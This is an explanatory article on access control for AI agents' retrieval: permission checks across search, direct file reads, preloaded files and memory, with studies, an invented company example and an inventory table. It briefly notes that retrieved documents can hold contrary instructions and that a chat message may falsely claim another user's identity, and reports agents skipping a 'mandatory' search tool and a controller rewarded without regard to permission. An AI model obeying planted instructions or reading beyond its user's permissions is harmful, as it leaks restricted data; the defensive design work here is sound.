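# Controlling what an AI agent may retrieve: access rules for search, direct file reads and memory

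## Finding the right text and being allowed to use it

Access control for AI agents means deciding which stored text an agent may read and enforcing that decision in software. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools. It can search a document store, open a file or run a command, then use the result to produce its next step. At each step, the model works from its training and from the text that the surrounding software has given it, which engineers call the context window. The training data doesn't include last week's contract with a customer, so anything the agent gets right about that contract, or discloses by mistake, has to come from the context window.

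The subject draws on two older fields: information retrieval, which studies how well a system finds text useful for a task, and computer security, which covers, among much else, whether a person or program is allowed to read a given text. Every passage an agent reads should be both useful and permitted, and these need separate tests because a high score for either is no evidence about the other.

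A hypothetical company illustrates the difference. Two employees, Ana and Ben, put their questions to the same assistant, which runs over 1,000,000 internal documents. Ana works in sales and may read 20,000 of them (2%): price lists, product sheets, the staff handbook, and correspondence with customers in her region. Ben works in finance and may read a different set, which includes margin forecasts and payroll.

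### How an agent's context comes together

Suppose Ana asks how large a discount she can offer Calder Foods, a customer whose contract is up for renewal. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the input, runs the tools and stores the notes. The model only produces text, including requests such as "open this file", which the harness carries out.

Instructions from the company or the vendor come first and set the assistant's job, its manner and the tools it can call. Next, the harness inserts preloaded files, such as a sales playbook, at the start of every session without any search. Whoever configured the loading decided the permissions for these files, perhaps a year ago and perhaps without realizing it. The agent then sends a query to a search index, and the harness adds the best-matching passages to the context window. The agent may also read files directly,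 by opening one by name or scanning a folder for a word. Direct reads bypass the index, so a permission check that exists only in the index never runs. Last, the harness may add agent memory, which consists of notes it kept from earlier sessions. The order varies by product, and memory in particular often loads at the start. If Ana and Ben share a memory store, a note from Ben's session on Monday can appear in Ana's window on Tuesday.

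Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of how agents store and recall information, writes one step of this loop as

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

where x_t is the new input, M_t the agent's memory, R the function that reads from it, g_t the current goals, π the model's policy and a_t the action that results. The same form fits a document store if M_t includes the documents. R has two arguments, and the person asking is not one of them. Unless x_t happens to carry her identity, Ana gets the same passages as Ben when she types the same words. A governed system needs a third argument, p, for the principal: the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. Much of the engineering in this area comes down to getting p into R, and keeping it there on every route.

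Someone or something also has to choose what R returns. Du considers this perhaps the most consequential and least discussed part of memory design, and describes three arrangements. A programmer can hard-code a rule, such as always returning the ten nearest passages. The harness can expose search and storage as tools and let the model decide when to call them. Or developers can use reinforcement learning to train the model to manage its own store. A hard-coded rule is predictable but doesn't adapt to circumstances. In the other two arrangements, the model selects its own context, and nobody at the company chooses the passage in advance or reviews the model's choice.

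An agent has to choose which text to load. A million documents do not fit in its context window, and Du points to evidence that models recall material in the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end.

### Similarity, recall and precision

Most document search for agents relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The index stores these vectors in advance. When a query arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the search engine compares it with every stored vector and returns the k passages whose vectors are closest. This is called top-k search, and k is often ten or twenty. With very large stores, the engine finds the nearest vectors approximately to save time. Closeness is a stand-in for usefulness, and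 sometimes a poor one. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" when the useful record is a crash log from two sessions earlier, which may look nothing like the question.

Two fractions describe how well the search did. Precision is the share of returned passages that are useful. Recall is the share of all useful passages in the store that the search returned. Say that eight passages bear on Ana's question about Calder Foods, and that the top ten results include six of them:

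- precision = 6 / 10 = 0.60
- recall = 6 / 8 = 0.75

Five of the eight useful passages, including four of the six the engine found, are in finance's margin forecast, which Ana may not read. Precision is still 0.60 and recall is still 0.75, because neither measure takes permission into account.

The omission also distorts testing in the other direction. An assistant that respects Ana's permissions can return at most three of the eight passages, so a tester who scores it against the full list will report a recall of 0.375 and conclude that the search is broken. The fair denominator is three for Ana and a different number for Ben, so testers of a system with permissions have to measure retrieval quality separately for each person, or at least for each group.

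### Why better search can make a leak worse

Retrieval quality is how well the retrieved text serves the task. Retrieval governance consists of the rules on which text may or must reach the agent, for whom, for what use and when, and the enforcement of those rules. For Ana's question, quality and governance combine as follows.

| | Ana may read it | Ana may not read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful** | The current discount policy for her region: what the assistant should find | The margin forecast for Calder Foods: a precise answer, and a leak |
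| **Not useful** | The staff handbook: harmless, but it takes up space in the window | Warehouse payroll: no help with the answer, and still a leak |

Improving search quality makes the results more relevant, so more of them fall in the top row of the table. It doesn't keep out the results in the right-hand column, which the user isn't allowed to see. The margin forecast would get a high quality score, even though it is the worst result in the table for the company.

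Without a permission check, a better search engine can put more forbidden passages in Ana's window. Suppose there are eight useful passages, five of them finance passages she may not read. An old engine finds three of the eight, including one from finance. Its replacement finds six, including four from finance, and a still better engine finds all eight. Recall rises from 0.375 to 0.75 to 1, and the number of forbidden passages in her window rises from one to four to five, although nobody changed her rights or the index. The permission check was missing from the start, but the old engine's low recall hid the problem.

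The number of forbidden documents a search returns can be a misleading measure of harm. An engine that picked ten documents at random from the company's million would return, on average, 9.8 that Ana may not read, but most would be old invoices and meeting notes of no interest to her. A good engine returns fewer forbidden documents but does more damage, because the ones it returns answer the question. With a sound permission check, a better engine improves the results without exposing forbidden documents. That is a strong reason to fix permissions before improving search, though whether to check them before or after ranking is a separate question.

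Even before semantic search, the usefulness of information was not enough to justify access to it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes an airline whose reservation agents can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the list of everyone who has one. The list might well help an agent answer a request from the police, but the airline withholds it so that such a request goes to the right level of management.

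Practitioners sometimes overlook the difference between finding text and being allowed to use it. In an undated HackerNoon opinion piece, someone who helped build an internal document assistant complains that people discussing these systems almost always talk about retrieval quality and hardly ever about whether users can tell the system where to look. The complaint seems fair, though it is one person's impression. The proposed remedy, letting users assemble their own sets of sources, still mostly addresses quality. Ana can usefully narrow a search to the folders she thinks relevant, but choosing a folder should never give her the right to read it.

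### Text the agent must read, and text it may only report

Permission to read is the largest and oldest part of governance, but it leaves out two kinds of rule that an assistant needs.

Some rules require the agent to read a particular text. For example, the company may require the assistant to consult the current discount policy before it quotes any figure. If the search ranks last year's policy higher and the assistant quotes from that, it has broken the rule even though Ana was allowed to read every document in the context window.

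The agent may report other text but not act on it. If Ben receives an email with new bank details for a supplier, the assistant may tell him what it contains but may not change the payment record based on it. Saltzer and Schroeder call controls that persist after the reader has the text "putting strings on information". Their example is a tax adviser who receives a client's income figures and must not pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. In 1975, few computer systems had such controls, and the mechanisms were incomplete. One of these systems, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything a program read and labelled the program's output with the highest level among them.

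Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into four sets: the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Access control governs the data. They call the rules on the other three "action control", which applies at the moment of action. The terms are their own and not an established standard, but the division is a useful reminder that correctly deciding whether an agent may read something does not determine how the agent may use it.

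### Subjects, objects and the rules that connect them

Security engineers worked out most of the vocabulary for permissions in the early 1970s, when users with different clearances began to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, defines a subject as a user, program or other entity that can access the system's resources, and an object as data, a program, a device or any other entity that subjects can access. When Ana opens a price list, she is the subject and the price list is the object. When the assistant opens it for her, the assistant is the subject. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, published by the US standards institute NIST, write that a subject need not be human, but that software acts on behalf of a person or organisation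 that has the authority. The assistant could be acting on behalf of Ana or the company.

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) represents permissions as a matrix, with a row for each domain (roughly, a context in which a program runs with its own powers) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the kinds of access that domain has to that object, such as "read" or "write". If Ana's sessions have their own row, it contains 1,000,000 cells, of which 20,000 contain "read" and the rest are empty. Nobody stores such a matrix whole. One compact method stores each column with its object, as a list of who may do what to it. This is an access control list, or ACL, which most document systems attach to each file. The alternative is to store each row with its domain, as a set of unforgeable tickets called capabilities.

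ACLs are easy to check but tedious to maintain. The owner decides who gets access before any request arrives, and each entry stays until somebody removes it. Hu and colleagues warn that people therefore accumulate access as they change jobs. If the company has listed Ana by name and she moves to marketing, someone has to check up to 20,000 lists.

Role-based rules answer this by attaching permissions to a job. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, start from a point about ownership: in many organisations the people who use information do not own it, the organisation does, so they should not be free to pass access on to whomever they like. A doctor may prescribe medicine and cannot hand that power to a nurse. Write AR(s) for the role that subject s is using now, RA(s) for the roles s may take, and TA(r) for the transactions open to role r, where a transaction is an operation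 tied to particular data ("read the savings file", and not just "read"). Three rules then suffice:

1. s can execute a transaction only if s has an active role: AR(s) ≠ ∅.
2. The active role must be one that s may take: AR(s) ⊆ RA(s).
3. s can execute transaction t only if t is open to the active role: t ∈ TA(AR(s)).

Each rule is an "only if" condition, so an individual's access can be limited further. For example, a trainee can hold the supervisor role without some of its powers. When Ana changes jobs, an administrator replaces her old role with a new one.

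Roles become unwieldy when the decision depends on several facts at once. Ana may read correspondence with customers in her own region, so a pure role scheme needs a "sales, north" role and a "sales, south" role, then versions of each for staff who have completed privacy training, and so on. Practitioners call this role explosion. Attribute-based rules avoid it by applying a written policy, at the time of the request, to attributes of the subject and object and to conditions such as time or place. A rule for Ana could allow reading if her department is sales and the document's region matches hers. Hu and colleagues treat ACLs and roles as special cases in which the only attribute is identity or role. The drawback of attribute-based rules is that somebody has to label each document with the correct region, and a wrong label leads to a wrong access decision.

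Some documents will have no label, so the system needs a default for them. Saltzer and Schroeder advise refusing access unless it has been explicitly permitted. A mistake under that rule tends to lock out someone who then complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions lets someone in and may go unnoticed for years. The system should therefore treat an unlabelled document as part of the 98% that Ana may not read.

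### The check that every access must pass

Access rules need something to enforce them. Anderson describes a reference monitor, which compares every access by every program with a list of what that user or program may do. Any mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without complete analysis and testing, there is no reason to trust that it meets the first two requirements.

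Anderson applied the test to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

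A language model fails the same test by a wider margin. An instruction in the context window such as "do not open finance files when you help sales staff" may well influence what the model does most of the time. But the model reads that instruction alongside everything it retrieves, and a retrieved document can contain contrary instructions, so the check is open to tampering. A model with billions of parameters is also far too large to test completely. The reference monitor therefore has to sit in the harness or the document store, where the model can't alter it. It also has to cover search, direct reads, preloaded files and memory, because even a perfect filter on the search index doesn't stop the agent from opening the same file by its path.

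The monitor also depends on correct identification of the user, as Anderson states explicitly. Lampson explains protection using an idealised system that marks each message with the sender's identity, in a stamp the sender cannot alter. Likewise, the assistant should get Ana's identity from her login, through the harness, and never from a sentence in the conversation that claims to be from Ben.

A search index's copy of the permissions can also go out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder, who call the requirement to check every access "complete mediation", tell designers to be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Their warning applies to an index that copies ACLs from the document store each night. If Ana loses access to a folder at noon, the index still treats her as a permitted reader until the next copy.

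### Who, what, when and how

Before Ana and Ben get their assistant, the company has four questions to settle.

- **Who** sets the rules (the author of a document, the head of a department, a central security team), and whose permissions does the assistant carry when it reads for Ana?
- **What** may it read, what must it read, and what may it only report, counting the notes and summaries that it makes from documents as well as the documents?
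- **When** does the check run: as a document enters the index, as the query runs, as the file opens, or again next month, when an old note comes back into the window and Ana has moved to marketing?
- **How** does the software enforce the answer on each route into the context window, and what test would expose a route that somebody forgot?

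## Find out how the agent really gets its text

A company cannot check permissions on a route it doesn't know about, so it first needs to list every way stored text reaches the context window. It can draft this list from the assistant's configuration and the vendor's documentation. Only logs can show how much text arrives by each route, and the amounts sometimes surprise the people who built the system.

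In *I Spent a Week Optimizing a Road Nobody Drives On*, a first-person blog post, an AI agent describes finding that it rarely used its own memory search. Its harness loaded a main memory file, daily diaries and identity documents into the model's instructions at the start of every session. The agent also had a tool for semantic search over its memory files, which the tool's description called a "mandatory recall step" before any answer about earlier work, decisions, dates or people. After studying for several days how the search handled Chinese text, the agent checked the log to see how often it had called the tool. It found three calls on 1 February 2026, two on 2 February, and none in the following 23 days, when it wrote posts, debugged code and managed projects.

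According to the post, the preloaded files already answered the questions. The store held about 52 files, few enough to fit in the context window, so a search would have added a step and returned little new text. This explanation is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the log. The first two searches had returned nothing because nobody had configured the embedding provider, and the third returned one passage that scored 0.353, just above the cut-off of 0.35. If the agent's notes recorded those failures, it had a second reason not to search.

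This is an anecdote about one system, with no comparison run. The agent skipped search, but the harness loaded the files it relied on instead, so the case doesn't show the agent choosing them. Even so, a permission filter inside that search tool would have checked nothing for 23 days, while text from the memory files entered every session by another route. The word "mandatory" in a tool description also enforced nothing, which matters for any rule about required reading.

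A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a similar mismatch in a forum thread, *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?* The settings panel showed the code as fully indexed, but the logs showed only file reads and grep, a command that finds the lines containing a given string or pattern. Cursor replied that it decides which tools the agent gets, that the set changes over time, and that the agent in question currently relies mainly on grep and file reads. The agent had no semantic search tool, so a customer who wrote "search index" in the inventory based on the settings panel would have been wrong. Even a correct inventory may become wrong after an update.

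### What an agent picks when it picks its own context

Self-curated context is text that the agent selects for itself. The agent chooses the words of each query, which files to open and in what order, when to stop looking, and which notes to keep for later.

To answer Ana's question about a discount for Calder Foods, the agent might scan her correspondence folder for "Calder", open the three most recent emails, find the phrase "tier B", scan the price lists for that phrase and stop at the first percentage it finds. It then saves a note: "Calder Foods, tier B, 12%". If it had opened the price lists first, it would have had no reason to look for tier B. One more email might have shown that Calder moved to tier A in June. The log records what the agent opened, so nobody reading it can tell which unopened file would have changed the answer.

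*GrepSeek* (2026) trained a model to search a collection by writing shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. Nearly all its searches looked for a fixed string, which misses any other spelling of the same name, and 70% of its commands chained several filters. The model issued 2.3 to 2.7 commands per question on datasets whose questions need a single fact, 2.8 to 3.8 where the answer linked several facts, and 6.9 on a harder benchmark that allowed up to 16 turns. Matches arrive in file order rather than order of relevance, so a model that habitually keeps only the first lines of output can miss the most relevant ones.

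All this searching takes up much of an agent's work. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports experiments on Claude Code and Codex, the command-line agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Depending on the model and the folder layout, 57% to 89% of their turns were searches, counting directory listings, and those searches made up 22% to 50% of the cost of a run. The agents averaged 3 to 6 search turns per run in a single folder with descriptive file names, and 7 to 16 in a tree ten levels deep with random names. Whoever names the company's files therefore has some influence over what the agent reads. Directory listings can also disclose information. If Ana sees a file called "Calder Foods, contract termination", she learns something even if she can never open it.

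### Fixed rules, prompted control and learned control

Du calls hard-coded rules heuristic control. If the model decides when to call its tools, the term is prompted self-control, and if training shapes that choice, it is learned control. Each needs a different kind of inspection. Heuristic control can cover storage as well as search, with rules such as summarising every twenty turns or deleting records older than ninety days, and anyone can read those rules in the configuration.

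Du's standard example of prompted self-control is MemGPT, an agent system that gives the model one function to add to its core memory and another to search its archive. The results depend on how well the model follows instructions and how clearly the developers described the tools. The agent with the 23-day log combined two policies, a fixed rule that loaded files and a search tool the model could call or ignore. Most products probably combine both too, so an inventory needs to record the policy for each route separately.

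Du illustrates learned control with Agentic Memory, a system in which reinforcement learning taught a model when to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard, and the model picked up tactics such as summarising before its context window was full. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, left the language model alone and trained a small controller beside it, MemCon. The controller keeps a table with a score Q(φ, a) for each memory action a in each situation φ. A situation combines facts such as the type of goal, the size of the memory and whether the agent has just repeated itself. The actions include retrieving at various depths, searching again with a different query, inserting a plan that worked before, and doing nothing. At each decision the controller takes the action with the highest value of

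Q(φ, a) + c √( ln N(φ) / N_a(φ) )

where N(φ) is the number of decisions it has made in that situation, N_a(φ) is how many of those were action a, and c sets how much it experiments. The second term is large for actions it has rarely tried, so it keeps testing alternatives to its current favourite. After each task it adjusts the scores according to the outcome. With GPT-4.1-mini as the language model, MemCon raised average success on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points over G-Memory, the memory system it was controlling, and used 10.9% to 24.1% fewer input tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

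MemCon's reward has terms for success, failure and speed, but none for permission. A controller trained with that reward will learn to fetch the margin forecast if it helps to answer Ana's question. This kind of training improves retrieval from the documents the controller can reach, but someone else has to decide which documents those are. An inspector can check a fixed retrieval rule by reading the configuration. If the model or a trained controller decides what to retrieve, the company needs logs as evidence, and new ones whenever the model changes or the controller has learned more.

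### How well direct reads work

Studies that compare direct reads with search usually assign the agent one method or the other, so they measure how well each method works when an agent uses it, but not which one the agent would have chosen.

The most favourable result for direct reads comes from *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions over a fixed collection of documents. One agent queried an embedding-based search engine. The other had ordinary terminal tools instead, a setup Li and colleagues call direct corpus interaction. Accuracy was 69.0% with the search engine and 80.0% with the terminal tools, and the cost of the whole evaluation fell from $1,440 to $1,016.

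The terminal agent did better largely because it could look for an exact phrase inside a file, read the lines around it, and combine two weak clues in one command. If a search engine returns ten snippets, the agent can't do this with the passages left out. Better coverage, which Li and colleagues define as the share of a question's relevant documents that appear anywhere in the agent's trace, explains less of the gain. The terminal agent often did better even when the search agent had already surfaced some or all of those documents. Li and colleagues also report that the terminal agent beat the strongest search agent by 30.7 points on questions that link several facts, but that search agent was another team's published system, so the two differed in more than their reading method.

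Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with vector search (search by embeddings) on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. They used four harnesses: their own, called Chronos, and the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They also tested two ways of giving the model the search results, either directly in the context window or in a file that the agent had to open. Four of the ten pairings of model and harness show the range of scores, given as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

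| Model and harness | grep, direct | grep, via file | vector, direct | vector, via file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1 | 55.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 86.2 | 85.3 | 62.9 | 72.4 |

Grep beat vector search in all ten pairings with direct delivery, but vector search won in five when delivery was through a file. With grep, Opus's score fell by 16.4 points when it moved from Chronos to Claude Code, a bigger difference than most of the gaps between the two search methods.

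There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The narrowest gap, 76.7% against 75.0%, is two questions out of 116. Every Chronos run, even those labelled "grep only", began with fifteen vector search results already in the window. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that the questions often have literal answers, such as dates and counts, which suit exact matching. More worryingly, their second experiment gives different scores for what appears to be the same set-up. Opus in Claude Code, with grep and the full history, scored 76.7% in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second. In Chronos, grep led in the first experiment, but vector search led in the second, by 92.2% to 89.7%. We can safely conclude that grep can compete with vector search on this kind of material, but the results don't establish how large its lead is.

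The size of the collection matters more. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same 500 questions on collections of 28 sizes, from 1,144 to 511,959 documents, all from a fictional company's wikis, emails, tickets and chats. Every collection had the same relevant and misleading documents, and only the amount of background material changed. One system was an agent that listed, searched and read files, with up to 80 model calls per question. Another used BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by how often the query's words occur in them, giving rare words more weight. Both systems used Qwen3.6-27B.

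| Documents | File-reading agent | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 77.4 | 74.7 |
| 6,980 | 69.9 | 70.1 |
| 21,614 | 62.6 | 64.9 |
| 131,876 | 50.9 | 55.2 |
| 511,959 | 30.7 | 50.5 |

At the smallest size, the agent's lead is within the margin of error, and the agent used 39 times as many tokens per question. At the largest, it ran out of calls on 31% of questions, but its accuracy also fell on the questions it finished. A stronger model might have stayed accurate at larger sizes. Embedding search, which used a small embedding model, did worse than BM25 at every size.

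Ana's company has 1,000,000 documents, well beyond the size at which the file-reading agent's performance collapsed. But Ana may read only 20,000 of them, and at about that size the two methods were 2.3 points apart. Restricting the assistant to her documents before it starts looking makes its search much easier, so these figures suggest that a permission boundary could improve direct reads as well as make them safe.

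Direct reads are also harder for the model. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) compares small models trained to find the right files in a code base using either grep or a semantic search tool. The models with semantic search picked files more accurately on both benchmarks and at every stage of training, and they settled at about two searches per task. Semantic search lets a small model describe what the code does instead of guessing what the programmers called things, as it has to with grep.

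### Whether agents choose direct reads

Finding out which tool agents prefer requires giving them both and counting how often they use each. There is little public evidence of this kind, and much of it comes from companies that sell the tools.

The best counts of how agents search come from JetBrains, which makes programming editors. In *We Gave Agents IDE-Native Search Tools. They Got Faster and Cheaper* (2026), the company gave coding agents its editor's indexed search alongside the usual shell commands. Codex sent 91% of its search calls to the editor's search, Claude Opus 53% and Claude Haiku 28%. The rest went to grep and to find, a command that looks for files by name. The new tool came with a prompt about searching, so these shares don't show what the agents would have done unprompted. JetBrains also didn't publish the number of searches. Its explanation is that Claude has less use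 for the new tool because it is already good at searching code with shell commands. This may be right, but the test wasn't designed to check it.

CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes an engineer's experiment on Kubernetes, a large open-source system for running software across many machines. (CNCF is the foundation that hosts Kubernetes.) The article mentions in passing that, in early trials, agents with both a search index and a full copy of the code skipped the index whenever the bug report named specific files. That seems sensible, since the agents already knew which files to open. But it spoiled the comparison, so the engineer told the agents to query the index first. The article doesn't report how often they had skipped it.

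In *SelfSearch* (2026), a study of agents that rewrite their own tools, the finished agents had a shell and a text-search tool from an earlier round of self-improvement. They used the search tool in 7.8% to 25.7% of tasks, depending on the agent. The count excludes grep commands in the shell, so the agents may have searched just as often that way.

Vendors' general statements are a poor guide to how a particular installation searches. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) announced that the agent now had semantic search besides grep, would use it "when appropriate", and finished tasks in 2% less time with no change in quality. GitHub gave no figure for how often it was appropriate. At Cursor, Heule, Jia and Jain write that their agent uses both grep and semantic search heavily and does best with the two together, but the forum thread about Cursor shows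 an agent with no semantic search at all.

In the JetBrains figures, the mix varied between models from 28% to 91% with the same tools. If a company switches its assistant to another model, most of the assistant's reading may move from a route with a permission check to one without, even if nobody changes the permissions.

### Memory as a folder of files

An agent may also read its own notes directly. *MemFS*, from Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, describes storing each agent's memory as a folder of text files that the agent reads and edits with ordinary file tools. Files at the top level are included in the model's instructions on every turn. Files in subfolders that have their own index page are left out until the agent opens them, and it uses the file names and index pages to choose which to open. There is no semantic index unless someone installs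 one. Text from the folder therefore reaches the model either automatically or when the agent opens a file, and an agent that saves a note at the top level adds it to the instructions for all its later sessions.

*Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether this works as memory grows. The researchers varied the shape of the store (folders that the agent organised, an unedited dump of the record, or search over chunks of text), the tools, and the strength of the models that managed and searched it. Organised folders roughly halved the resources needed for retrieval where there was a lot of material, but didn't improve answers for any agent in the study. As the store grew, only the strongest managing model kept it organised. Changing the tools reshaped the store as much as changing the model did. This matters for a company that plans to attach permissions to an agent's folders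 ("anything under /finance is for Ben's team"), because the agent may not keep finance notes under /finance for long.

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents SoMem, which gives the agent similar freedom with more supervision. The system stores the original conversations as records that the agent can't alter. The agent writes topic documents based on these records, decides how to group and revise the documents, and links its statements to the records that support them. Ordinary code checks every edit and rejects any with a broken link. When a question arrives, the harness loads a short core file, a list of recent notes and an inventory of files, and the agent then searches and reads as it likes. On three benchmarks about long conversations, SoMem beat the best alternative by 2.00 to 3.10 percentage points. On one of them, the best alternative was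 to give the model the whole history.

Fu and colleagues then blocked parts of the memory to see which mattered. On the LoCoMo benchmark, accuracy fell from 88.96% to 86.04% without the topic documents and to 80.32% without the original records. So the agent's own summaries helped, but the source text helped more. They ran each condition only once, and the code can verify that a link's target exists but not that the summary is true. The links are useful for access control whether or not they improve accuracy, because a harness can use them to trace a note to its source and check whether Ana may read that source.

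### Does the agent know best?

Rules about what agents read may only make their answers worse if agents already find text well by themselves, and some evidence supports this objection. Li and colleagues got an 11-point improvement by removing a search engine and letting the model look for text itself. MemCon, which adapted retrieval to the situation, did better than G-Memory, which used fixed settings. The agents that skipped an index to open a file named in a bug report saved time.

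But agents also choose badly, especially about when to stop. In the CNCF experiment, which covered nine bugs, agents that could read the whole code base saw that one bug was already partly fixed and stopped there, missing a second change that the repair needed. On another bug, an agent told to query the index first found a part of the system it needed to understand before writing its fix, which was better designed as a result. The engineer concluded that agents with both tools did best only when they had to use the index. Nine bugs with one run each is a small test, though a direct one. In a worse case, the agent with the 23-day log was asked for something it had written down and used 163,000 tokens looking everywhere except in the file that contained it.

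None of these studies scored an agent on whether it was entitled to read what it read, so even a clear win for the agent's judgement would only show better retrieval. An agent can decide how to search and still be bound by rules on what it may or must read. Ana's assistant can choose its queries, which files to open and in what order among her 20,000 documents, while the harness keeps it away from the other 980,000 and makes it open the current discount policy before it quotes a figure. The objection is strong against rules that micromanage the search, such as always running a semantic query first, but very weak against limits on which documents the agent can reach.

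### An inventory for Ana's assistant

To build the inventory, the company needs a record of the complete input that the harness sent to the model at each step. A log of tool calls is not enough, because it omits preloaded files and notes. Someone then traces each piece of stored text in that input to the route that brought it. If a piece has no matching tool call, the harness itself added it.

Suppose the company does this for 200 sessions in Ana's sales team. The numbers are invented. Each share is a proportion of all the stored text that reached the model, measured in tokens.

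| Route | What it brought | Who picked the text | Sessions | Share of text | Permission check today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files loaded at the start | Sales playbook, staff handbook | Whoever configured the harness | 200 | 30% | None |
| Notes loaded at the start | Notes from earlier sessions, some of them Ben's | An agent, in an earlier session | 200 | 12% | None |
| Search index | Price lists, customer emails | The agent's query and the engine's ranking | 64 | 14% | The user's own permissions, copied nightly |
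| Direct reads | Contracts and spreadsheets in shared folders | The agent | 151 | 38% | The assistant's own account, which can open finance folders |
| Notes opened on demand | Older notes on customers | The agent | 22 | 3% | None |
| Summaries of long sessions | Shortened versions of everything above | The model that wrote the summary | 18 | 3% | None |

The company had put its effort into the search index, which is the only route that checks the user's own permissions but supplied only 14% of the text. An auditor with only the tool-call log would have seen 55% of the text, which came from searches, direct reads and notes opened on demand. Direct reads are the most urgent problem because they supply the most text and can reach the margin forecast. The notes from Ben's sessions come next. The playbook and handbook have no check either, but everyone in sales may read both, so that gap does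 no harm until someone adds a third file to the list.

Some rows in the inventory may need splitting. RAGFlow, a system for searching company documents, can compile a collection into wiki pages, graphs and timelines for its agents to use. A search result may then be a page made from forty documents, of which Ana is allowed to read only thirty. The inventory should list compiled pages separately from originals, because the ACL of a single file doesn't determine who can read them.

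A route with a count of zero should stay in the table because it may be used later. The agent that never searched its memory had a store small enough to load whole. Once the store outgrows the context window, the harness will have to leave something out. The agent will then start using the search tool, whose cut-off nobody had tuned on real queries, whether or not anyone has checked the tool's permissions.

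## Decide who sets the rules and whose permissions the agent uses

In the inventory for Ana's assistant, direct reads brought in more text than any other route. The assistant made them through its own account, which could open finance folders. Whoever set up that account probably just wanted the product to work, but they also decided what Ana could learn from finance. The company should make that choice deliberately and settle who may grant or refuse access, and whose permissions the assistant uses when it reads.

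### Five parties with a say

| Party | Has | Lacks | Should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner, such as the head of finance | Knowledge of how sensitive a document is and who needs it | A view of other departments' documents | Who may read the document |
| Administrator | Company-wide rules, legal duties, a current list of staff | Knowledge of individual documents | What no assistant may read, and how people prove who they are |
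| User, such as Ana | The purpose of the request | The right to extend her own access | Which of her documents the assistant should use |
| Harness developer | Control over the routes into the context window | The company's policy, unless someone supplies it | How the software enforces the rules |
| Model | The request and the text retrieved so far | Reliable proof of who is asking, or of why an owner restricted a document | What to look for within the limits |

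When these parties disagree, a refusal from the owner or the administrator should override a permission from anyone else. If the head of finance accidentally shares the margin forecast with the whole company, the administrator's ban on assistants opening forecasts still applies. If the administrator connects the assistant to every shared folder, it must still follow the forecast's own ACL. An administrator with good reason to overrule an owner, such as a legal investigation, should change the document's permissions, which leaves a record, instead of giving the assistant a more powerful account.

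Ana, the developer and the model can narrow what the assistant reads but never widen it. They also can't exclude documents that the company requires it to consult, so Ana can tell it to ignore her old emails but not the discount policy. If Ana isn't allowed to read a required document, such as a list of customers under investigation for fraud, the software can't satisfy both rules in her session. It should then pass the quote to a colleague who is allowed to read the list.

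*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) calls the source of the rules the policy authority, which can be a person, a group or a regulation. A regulation is rarely enough by itself. The US health privacy law HIPAA limits who may see a clinical record, but it may not specify which nurse in a clinic may open which patient's file, so someone at the clinic has to decide that.

Rules also get lost when data moves. Greg Laws, an engineering leader at Cisco, gives the example of a sales system where sellers see only the customers in their own territory. Someone copies the customer table to a data warehouse with coarser permissions and gives a service account broad access to it. A dashboard then connects through that account and shows every territory to anyone with the link. Each team secured its own system, but the territory rule existed only in the first one. Laws recommends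 writing such rules down outside any single application, with a named owner. His article appeared on the blog of a company that supplies Cisco's data infrastructure, but following the advice doesn't require buying that company's product.

### Three identities to read with

The simplest arrangement is a shared service account. The assistant logs in to the document store as itself, whoever is asking, and the harness is supposed to remove anything the current user isn't allowed to see. The store's log records the same account for every read, so an investigator can't tell whether the assistant opened the forecast for Ben or for Ana. A service account is fine for documents that everyone in the company may read.

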